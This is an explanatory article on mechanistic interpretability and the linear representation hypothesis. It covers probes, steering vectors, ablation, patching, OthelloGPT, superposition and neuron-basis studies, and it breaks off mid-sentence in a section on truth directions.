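# When a Behavior Can Be Captured by a Single Direction in Activation Space

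## What does it mean to say that a behavior is a direction?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in a series of steps, and uses the result to predict how the text continues. Researchers have often reported that a single direction in the space of these numbers corresponds to a recognizable property, such as the sentiment of a sentence (positive or negative), the truth of a statement, or the model's refusal of a harmful request. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by examining its internal computations.

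Finding a direction for a dangerous behavior could let developers watch for the behavior while the model runs, or suppress it, without retraining. Measuring how far the model's activations lie along the direction takes a few thousand multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model, and pushing them along it takes one addition per activation. But "this behavior is a direction" can refer to several different findings, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

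### Activations, layers and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Meta's open model Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

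Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes the vector at each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector at any layer equals the original plus every update so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position, treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

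A direction in that space is a vector of length 1. To find how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $v$, multiply the matching entries and add up the products. The result is the projection, $h \cdot v$. Three dimensions are enough to see it work. Take the activation $h = (3, 1, 2)$ and the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$:

$$h \cdot v = 3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0 = 2.6$$

The projection grows with the length of the activation. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out and compares only where two vectors $x$ and $y$ point:

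$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). For $h$ and $v$ above, it is about 0.69. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.69 would be striking.

A claim about a direction needs to specify a layer and a position, because the same word can have very different activations at different layers. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) followed negated phrases such as "Don't doubt it" through GPT2-small, an early OpenAI model. In the first couple of layers, "doubt" projected onto the negative side of their sentiment direction. A few layers later it projected onto the positive side, presumably because the network had by then incorporated the "Don't".

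### Finding a direction

To find a direction, researchers usually start with a set of contrastive pairs. The two inputs in each pair differ in whether they show the behavior but are otherwise as alike as possible. For sentiment, a pair might be a short film review with a positive adjective and the same review with a negative one. The researchers run the model on both inputs and record the activations at a chosen layer and position.

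The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Average the activations $h_i^{+}$ from the $N_+$ inputs with the behavior, average the activations $h_j^{-}$ from the $N_-$ inputs without it, and subtract:

$$m = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i} h_i^{+} \; - \; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{j} h_j^{-}$$

Dividing $m$ by its own length gives a direction.

The other common recipe is a linear probe, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activation's entries into a probability that the behavior is present:

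$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The probe's direction is $w$ scaled to length 1. The difference of means doesn't account for how widely the activations scatter around each average, whereas a probe can give less weight to a noisy axis if that separates the two classes better. The two methods sometimes give nearly the same direction. In the first layer of GPT2-small, the two sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues obtained had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

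### Testing a direction

Both methods return a direction even if the labels are meaningless. Testing a probe on new examples can reveal this problem, but it doesn't show whether the direction affects what the model does. To find that out, researchers change the activations while the model runs.

Steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 2$ the example activation becomes $(4.2, 2.6, 2)$, and its projection rises from 2.6 to 4.6. Many experiments add a multiple of the raw difference $m$ instead, so a multiplier of 1 shifts the activation by the average gap between the two classes.

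Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

Here that means subtracting $2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which leaves $(1.44, -1.08, 2)$, with a projection of zero. Zero is a slightly arbitrary target, since the projections of ordinary activations may not center on it, and some researchers set the projection to its average over a dataset instead.

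Activation patching borrows the new value from a second run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. Then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one:

$$h'_{\text{Colosseum}} = h_{\text{Louvre}}$$

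If the prediction moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Since both prompts are English sentences about the location of a building, the test leaves those facts undisturbed, which ablating the whole activation would not. To test a single direction, one copies over only the projection:

$$h' = h + \big( (h_{\text{source}} - h) \cdot v \big)\, v$$

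If the source activation were $(-1, 2, 0)$, with a projection of 1, the example activation would become $(2.04, -0.28, 2)$, which also has a projection of 1. Patching from a run that shows the behavior into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behavior, while patching the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

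One detail of the steering example deserves a second look. Adding $2v$ also raised the first entry of the activation from 3 to 4.2. If some unrelated concept happened to lie along that first axis, steering would have shifted it too. Networks may be full of such overlaps. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores many more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving them directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, although Barez and colleagues point out that other causes could produce the same pattern and that the hypothesis is still unproven for large models. Researchers try to untangle the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them:

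$$h \approx z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots, \quad \text{with most of the } z_i \text{ equal to zero}$$

Researchers don't have to specify a behavior before learning a dictionary of directions. Afterwards, they look at the texts on which each direction is active and try to say what those texts have in common. These directions need the same tests as any others, because a direction can look meaningful without affecting the output.

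### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a behavior is one direction might mean any of the following:

1. Projection on the direction tells inputs with the behavior from inputs without it.
2. Adding the direction to activations produces the behavior.
3. Removing the direction from activations stops the behavior.
4. The direction means the same thing in every context.

Sentiment is a good place to see these come apart, because it is simple and researchers have tested all four.

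Sentiment is easy to read from a single direction. Tigges and colleagues found a usable direction from just 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. They also had GPT-4 label the words in ordinary web text with the most extreme projections as positive or negative. Classifying these words by their projections matched GPT-4's labels for 78% to 89% of them, depending on how the direction had been found. Adding the direction to a model's activations can also change the sentiment of its output, at least in simple settings. When they added increasingly negative multiples of the direction to GPT2-small as it continued a rave review, the continuations became steadily more hostile but stayed readable. Adding and subtracting a direction may not work equally well. In *Negative Before Positive* (2026), adding a sentiment direction to a small Llama model moved all 50 neutral prompts toward the positive,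 while subtracting it moved only 70% of them toward the negative.

A direction can work for both reading and steering a behavior without being the best at both. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a series of directions running from a probe-like one to the plain difference of means. They tested each for reading and for steering in three models, holding the disturbance to unrelated text fixed. For both sentiment and truthfulness, the direction that read best was never the one that steered best. The gap was widest for truthfulness, where the direction that read best shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

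The evidence on removal is more mixed. Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b, another open model, on movie reviews it had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ablating only at commas, where the model apparently stores a summary of the preceding clause, caused almost half of the drop. This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, although the experiment used a separate direction for each layer and the model kept some ability to classify the reviews.

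*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker effect. The study derived eight emotion directions (joy, anger, fear and so on) in two small Qwen models. A probe given only the eight projections classified the sentiment of tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. But removing the entire space those directions span lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing a random space, with the size of the disturbance matched. On movie reviews the difference was even smaller and not statistically reliable. The probe's high accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the effect of the ablation. The two experiments don't clearly contradict each other, because Khan and colleagues intervened at only one layer, and a model may well carry sentiment along other directions or rebuild it later.

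The hardest requirement to meet is that a direction mean the same thing in every context. Tigges and colleagues patched the difference-of-means direction between positive and negative inputs in Pythia-1.4b. This reversed the model's prediction 82% of the time on template reviews like those used to compute the direction, but only 17% of the time on phrases from real reviews. A direction trained specifically to make patching succeed still reversed only 54% of predictions on the real phrases.

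In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied what a shared direction leaves out. They wrote good and bad outcomes for 221 small events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, in four tones and for four audiences, and took the difference in activations between each good version and its bad counterpart. Averaged over many events, the differences pointed almost the same way whatever the tone or audience, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more to the shared direction. But the shared direction typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of an individual difference.

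Both findings can be true at once. For example, the differences $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ average to $(1, 0)$, a direction they share, but only a fifth of each one's squared length lies along it. In the real data, some of the remainder must come from the particular words of each text, but not all of it, because Du and colleagues could identify the tone and audience from the remainder more often than with shuffled labels. So the models had a sentiment direction that was consistent across contexts, but it made up only a small part of the difference between each happy text and its unhappy counterpart.

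How much of this matters depends on whether the direction is used for monitoring or control. Monitoring only requires detecting the behavior from the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the monitoring Google now runs on its Gemini models. The best probes matched the accuracy of a language model doing the same check at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because they reuse activations that already exist. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the designs that coped better first put each activation through a small neural network, so they no longer relied on a single direction. Control also requires that adding or removing the direction reliably changes what the model does. Steering needs little data and leaves the model's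 weights unchanged, but Braun notes that a vector that works on average may barely affect some inputs and have the opposite of the intended effect on others.

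## What exactly does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

The linear representation hypothesis generalizes the idea behind the sentiment direction. It holds that networks in general represent features as directions in activation space. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worded it roughly this way in a 2022 paper on superposition. A feature can be any property of the input that researchers try to read from activations or change by editing them.

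In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify using a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector. How well it justifies these methods depends on which version of the hypothesis is assumed.

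### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

The idea is older than large language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues examined the vectors that an early neural language model had learned for individual words, and found regularities such as:

$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}} \approx v_{\text{man}} - v_{\text{woman}}$$

If the two differences match, adding a single gender vector turns male words into female ones, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". This arithmetic became a standard test using questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", where the predicted answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

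GloVe, a set of word vectors, reportedly answered 75% of such questions correctly. On BATS, a larger collection of analogies published in 2016, its accuracy was below 30%. The word vectors had linear structure for some relations, but results on the original test overstated how many.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) describes a related proposal from 2016, the linear subspace hypothesis, as the claim that all of a model's information about a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, lies in a linear subspace. A subspace can have several dimensions, so the hypothesis allows more than one direction per concept. It is stricter than the wording of Elhage and colleagues in that it rules out any information about the concept outside that subspace.

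That wording is also vague about how many features it covers. In 2024 the researcher Lewis Smith distinguished a strong reading, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak reading, in which only some features are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong reading. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

The weak form is much harder to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. Taken literally, it can be proved with one good example, but then it predicts nothing about the next feature anyone studies. Lee and colleagues add that even features with the same name can differ. In one study, "gender" means changing "king" to "queen", while in another it means gender bias in sentences about nurses, and a direction that works for one may not work for the other. New models also keep replacing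 the ones researchers have tested.

### Three versions and a choice of geometry

A different source of ambiguity is what it means for a concept to be linear in the first place. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three meanings:

- **Subspace:** the differences between all pairs that vary only in the concept, such as king/queen and man/woman, point the same way.
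- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then proved that the three are connected at the very end of the network. There, the model compares its final activation $h$ with a vector $u_y$ for each word $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to $e^{h \cdot u_y}$, so the log odds of "queen" against "king" are:

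$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

If the subspace version holds for these word vectors, every female-minus-male difference is a positive multiple of one direction $g$. The log odds are then a multiple of $h \cdot g$, which is what a linear probe computes. The multiple may differ between king/queen and the French roi/reine, but the direction is the same.

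To intervene, we add a second vector, $s$, to $h$. This raises the odds of "queen" if $s \cdot g$ is positive. To avoid also changing the odds of French over English, $s$ must be perpendicular to the direction for French. Suppose the gender direction $g$ is $(1, 0)$ and the French direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $g$ itself would make French more likely too, because their dot product is 0.6. Adding $(0.8, -0.6)$ instead favors female words without affecting the language. So even a perfectly linear concept can require different directions for reading it and changing it.

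Park and colleagues showed that this mismatch depends on the coordinates. In the example, we can transform the word vectors so that the gender direction becomes $(1, 0)$ and the French direction becomes $(0, 1)$, and transform the activations to compensate. Every product $h \cdot u_y$ stays the same, so the model makes identical predictions. But the cosine similarity between the two concepts drops from 0.6 to 0, and the steering vector becomes $(0.8, 0)$, which points the same way as the gender direction.

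Training depends only on the predictions, so in this setting it gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to the other. This is a problem for anyone interpreting cosine similarities. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

Park and colleagues' solution was to choose the geometry on principle. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language can, and they require such concepts to be perpendicular. To estimate a suitable geometry, they assumed that learning that a random vocabulary word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This led them to replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product:

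$$\langle g, g' \rangle_C = g^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} g'$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. Under a causal inner product, the directions for reading and for intervening are the same. More than one inner product meets this requirement, and Park and colleagues picked the simplest candidate.

Researchers found linear representations in Llama 2-7B for gender, translation, plurals and the relation between countries and capitals, but not for the relation between parts and wholes. The evidence that the geometry captures meaning is weaker. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that the perpendicularity they observed appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Random directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so finding two unrelated concepts at right angles is weak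 evidence that the geometry reflects their meaning.

The proofs also apply only to the last layer, where each word's score is a single dot product with the activation. Most experiments find the clearest directions in earlier layers. In one 28-layer model, for example, reading and steering worked best at layer 15 for a group of behaviors that included refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues list this gap between theory and experiment as an open problem. No one has yet extended the proofs to the middle of a network, so they can't justify a steering vector there.

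### What a testable claim has to specify

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" isn't a well-defined question. A testable claim has to specify the model, the location in the model, the feature, and the data used to test it. Changing any of these can change the answer. The sentiment direction, for example, worked on template reviews but mostly failed on phrases from real ones, and only the data had changed.

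The claim must also say whether it concerns how a representation forms or how the model uses it. Formation is about the path from the input to the activation. Let $h(x)$ be the activation for input $x$ at the chosen location, and $y(x)$ the correct value of the feature. Lee and colleagues count the feature as linearly represented if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ keep the average error on the data within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$:

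$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\text{error}\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

A yes-or-no feature can count as linear if a linear probe is wrong at most, say, 5% of the time. This error tolerance is part of the claim, so two researchers with different tolerances can agree on every measurement but disagree about whether the feature is linear.

Use concerns how the activation affects the output. A probe alone can't establish it, so researchers intervene on the activation, for example by adding a vector or copying in a projection from another run, and check whether the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed.

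The definition improves on "some features are directions", but it doesn't settle whether one direction is enough, because $W$ can have several rows, each corresponding to a different direction. For example, a linear readout can recover both coordinates of a point on a circle, so even a circular feature may count as linearly represented if the target is the pair of coordinates. Anyone claiming that a behavior is a single direction has to state that as a separate claim.

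Some researchers instead use statistical tests to check whether activations are more linear than they would be if the labels were shuffled. These tests can reject chance as an explanation, but they can't show that the structure is linear rather than something more complicated. They also require assumptions about what activations would look like without linear structure.

Lee and colleagues especially criticize using the hypothesis as a slogan. Results from a different layer and a different feature don't justify using a linear method in a new study. The study's measurements remain valid, but no one can tell what the linear method missed without comparing it to a nonlinear one.

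### Black and white, or mine and yours

The standard example of how much the choice of feature matters comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. OthelloGPT is a small transformer with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It was trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves were legal next, without being given the rules or a description of the board.

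*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT and reported that nonlinear probes could recover the board from its activations, while linear probes did poorly. That looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether each square was mine, yours or empty from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than black, white or empty.

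| Probe | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, so the linear probe for black and white beat that baseline by at most 13 points. With a tolerance of 5% error, "black or white" fails at every point in the network, and "mine or yours" fails only at the two earliest.

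A simple geometric example shows how the same activations can give such different results. Suppose one axis has the value +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and another has +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A linear probe can distinguish mine from yours using the first axis alone. But a disc is black at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and white at the other two corners of the square. No straight line separates the black corners from the white ones, although a nonlinear probe can do so easily.

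The relative version is also the natural one for the task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. The network therefore doesn't need to represent either player's color.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model used these directions. In 1,000 positions, they added a direction at each layer to change a disc's owner, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. An earlier, more complicated method that used a nonlinear probe achieved 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left only 0.02 errors.

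An obvious worry is that redefining a feature after a failed test protects the weak hypothesis from refutation. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this worry themselves. A network that computes gravity might have a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. That neuron could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance. With enough freedom to redefine features, almost anything could count as linear.

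The Othello result is convincing because the new feature led to a further prediction, about steering, that could have failed. But the directions don't explain everything the model does. Late in the game, the model often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the full board, so it may use another method for those positions.

### How many features fit?

Superposition raises a question of capacity: how many features can a model store as directions before they interfere with one another? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, found that the answer depends on which half of the hypothesis one means. In linear representation, the activation is a sum of feature values $z_i$ multiplied by representation vectors $a_i$:

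$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

In linear accessibility, each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ such that $b_i \cdot h$ is close to $z_i$. Elhage and colleagues had moved from the first property to the second as if it followed automatically. It doesn't, because every other active feature can disturb the reading:

$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

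Suppose at most $k$ of the $m$ features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1. To keep the total disturbance below $\varepsilon$, it is enough for each overlap $b_i \cdot a_j$ to be smaller than $\varepsilon / k$. Among $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap is roughly $\sqrt{\log m / d}$. Setting this below $\varepsilon / k$ shows that, for a fixed error, a number of dimensions proportional to the following is enough:

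$$d \sim k^2 \log m$$

Garg and colleagues proved that no other arrangement can do much better. The number of dimensions needed only doubles when the number of stored features goes from a million to a trillion, but it quadruples when the number of active features goes from 10 to 20. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once.

With nonlinear decoding, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, which grows only in proportion to $k$ apart from the logarithm. A model could therefore store a feature as a direction that no linear probe can read accurately, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the direction is missing.

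The result also weakens the common assumption that unrelated features must have perpendicular directions. Each probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors can overlap heavily with one another, as the gender and French directions did above. The result concerns what is possible and doesn't show that trained models come close to the limit.

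### Are neurons the natural unit after all?

The hypothesis doesn't specify which directions matter. For several years, researchers usually assumed they would have to learn them, because individual neurons, the obvious candidates, seemed hopeless. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, citing one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders were meant to recover the cleaner underlying features.

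Research in 2026 has challenged this view. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's multilayer perceptrons were as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata (2026), a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and reported that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

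On this account, many neurons that look mixed started with one function and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself". The percentages come from a preliminary audit and depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one function. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch.

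Two later studies provide stronger evidence for some of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to seemingly unrelated prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the apostle, as the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

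In Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model had either a single role or one far more important than the rest, though some did have several important roles.

Activation space still has directions in it, because each neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call this a "context-gated steering vector", since the model adds it only when the context activates the neuron. These vectors give a finite list of directions that the model writes along. A difference of means can point anywhere, so it need not match any direction on that list. A researcher who finds a direction for some behavior can therefore reasonably ask which neurons write to it and what, if anything,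 they have in common.

However, expecting one neuron per behavior would be a mistake. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, even though the share of neurons kept active fell. If so many neurons help predict one token, a direction that summarizes the activity of many neurons may describe a behavior more usefully than a single neuron does.

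Superposition may also survive in the residual stream even if MLP neurons are mostly free of it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for this combination because the residual stream needs compression much more, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Directions would then still overlap in the residual stream, where researchers usually probe and steer. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

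## Why would training produce directions at all?

Language models learn by predicting the next word, and the training objective contains no term for storing gender or sentiment as a direction. If directions appear anyway, they must come from the architecture, the way training adjusts the weights, or the text. There is evidence for each, though most of it comes from models far simpler than the ones people use.

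### The pull of the last layer

The last layer scores each word by the dot product of its vector $u$ with the final activation $h$, so the model can make "queen" more likely relative to "king" only by raising $h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$. A context that indicates a woman should also shift the odds between "actress" and "actor", "aunt" and "uncle", and many other pairs. If all these vector differences point the same way, adding a single vector to $h$ shifts the odds for every pair. Otherwise, each pair needs a separate adjustment. A shared direction therefore takes fewer adjustments, but that doesn't prove that training finds one.

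In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that training produces directions, using a simplified model of text. The model is built from yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and female or not. Each word stands for one complete set of answers, so "king" and "queen" differ in exactly one. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. Training adjusts one vector per context and one per word. The softmax function turns their dot products into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

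Suppose first that gender is independent of everything else, so that the ratio $r$ of female to male words is the same in every context that leaves gender open. A model that has learned these odds must satisfy, for every such context:

$$h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}) = \log r = h \cdot (u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}})$$

Subtracting one side from the other shows that the gap between the two differences has a dot product of zero with every one of these context vectors. The two differences therefore have the same component in the space these context vectors span, and can differ only in directions orthogonal to it.

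This assumption is too strong for real text, where the ratio for monarchs is not the ratio for nurses. Jiang and colleagues' main argument drops it and looks instead at contexts that settle the question. If a sentence has made clear that the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" should be zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Let $h_F$ be the vector for a context that settles gender as female, $h_M$ the vector for one that settles it as male, and $\delta$ the female-minus-male difference for some pair of words. The relevant part of the loss is:

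$$L(\delta) = e^{-h_F \cdot \delta} + e^{\,h_M \cdot \delta}$$

This is the loss of a linear classifier that must put the two contexts on opposite sides. Gradient descent on such a loss is known to turn $\delta$ toward the maximum-margin direction, which puts both contexts as far as possible on their correct sides. That direction depends on $h_F$ and $h_M$ but not on which pair of words $\delta$ came from.

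For example, if $h_F = (1, 1)$ and $h_M = (-1, 1)$, the maximum-margin direction is $(1, 0)$. Suppose the difference for king and queen starts at $(0.2, 0.9)$ and the one for man and woman starts at $(0.1, -0.5)$. These are almost opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.91. But gradient descent increases the first entry of each without limit and shrinks the second toward zero, so their cosine similarity approaches 1.

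Jiang and colleagues also proved that if the context vectors train at the same time, from a suitable random start, $h_F - h_M$ ends up pointing the same way as the word differences. This bears on the coordinate problem that Park and colleagues raised. Gradient descent is more likely to reach some of the equivalent coordinate systems than others, which may be why ordinary cosine similarities are often informative even though nothing guarantees that they will be.

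In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies, the word differences for a given concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. In Llama 2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages aligned more closely with the matching word differences than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

The theorems cover only a small part of the real problem, with two contexts that each determine a single concept. In one simulation, when every context determined both of two concepts, the direction for the second concept depended on the value of the first. The model learned a common direction only when it also trained on contexts that determined the concepts separately. So the theory also predicts that directions will vary with context if the training text rarely separates one concept from another.

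The directions that training produces may not match the concepts people name, and a category that is obvious to a person may be a combination of several directions. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, containing a 1 wherever the word ever follows the context. They found that training in effect subtracts each column's average, breaks the table into its principal components, and learns the strongest first. In a toy dataset about organisms, the top component separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. But picking out mammals took a combination of two components, and picking out cats took three.

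### Which facts become linear

Some relations between things in the world turn out to be linear in a model and others don't. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether the difference comes down to how often the model has read about them. They took about two dozen factual relations, such as a country and its largest city, or a company and its chief executive. For each, they looked for one formula leading from the activation $s$ of the subject at a middle layer to the final activation $o$ that produces the answer:

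$$o \approx W s + b$$

A relation can pass this test without being a single direction, because $W$ can stretch and rotate the activation. Word arithmetic is the special case in which $W$ leaves $s$ unchanged and the relation consists only of adding $b$.

To test whether the formula captured something the model used, they ran it in reverse to edit activations. For example, they edited the activation for Miles Davis so that the model should say he plays the guitar rather than the trumpet. A relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work. They then counted how often each subject appeared near its answer in the training data of three open models, which meant searching about 2 trillion tokens for the two OLMo models.

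The causality score rose with the number of times subjects and answers co-occurred, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 when counting only subjects and 0.59 when counting only answers, so co-occurrence apparently matters most. Average scores passed 0.9 once subjects and answers had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The threshold applied even to early checkpoints of the OLMo models, and relations that had passed it after 41 billion tokens were very likely to be linear by then. Some relations below the threshold were linear too.

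Of five relations that Merullo and colleagues highlighted, largest cities scored best, chief executives came fourth, and stars' constellations came last. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but only 44% of the edits worked. The average star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times. The model could evidently retrieve these facts, but no single formula described how it did so.

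The link between frequency and linearity is regular enough that linearity can be used to estimate frequency. A predictor fitted to OLMo used measurements of linearity to estimate how often a term had appeared in GPT-J's training data, and was within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% when using the model's output probabilities. This is still a correlation, and Merullo and colleagues say that they can't draw causal conclusions without retraining the models on altered text. Countries also differ from stars in ways other than frequency. For instance, they appear in more kinds of sentence, and on Jiang and colleagues' account the variety of contexts could matter rather than the count.

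### How truth could get a direction

Truth is harder to explain than gender because it isn't a difference between two words. "Rome" makes some sentences true and others false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that models learn to track truth because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. A model that recognizes one false claim can then better predict what the text will claim next.

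Their evidence that real text has this property is weak. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place counts as false.

The toy model is more convincing. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. With many possible attributes, knowing which kind of example it is saves the model this many bits when it predicts the last token:

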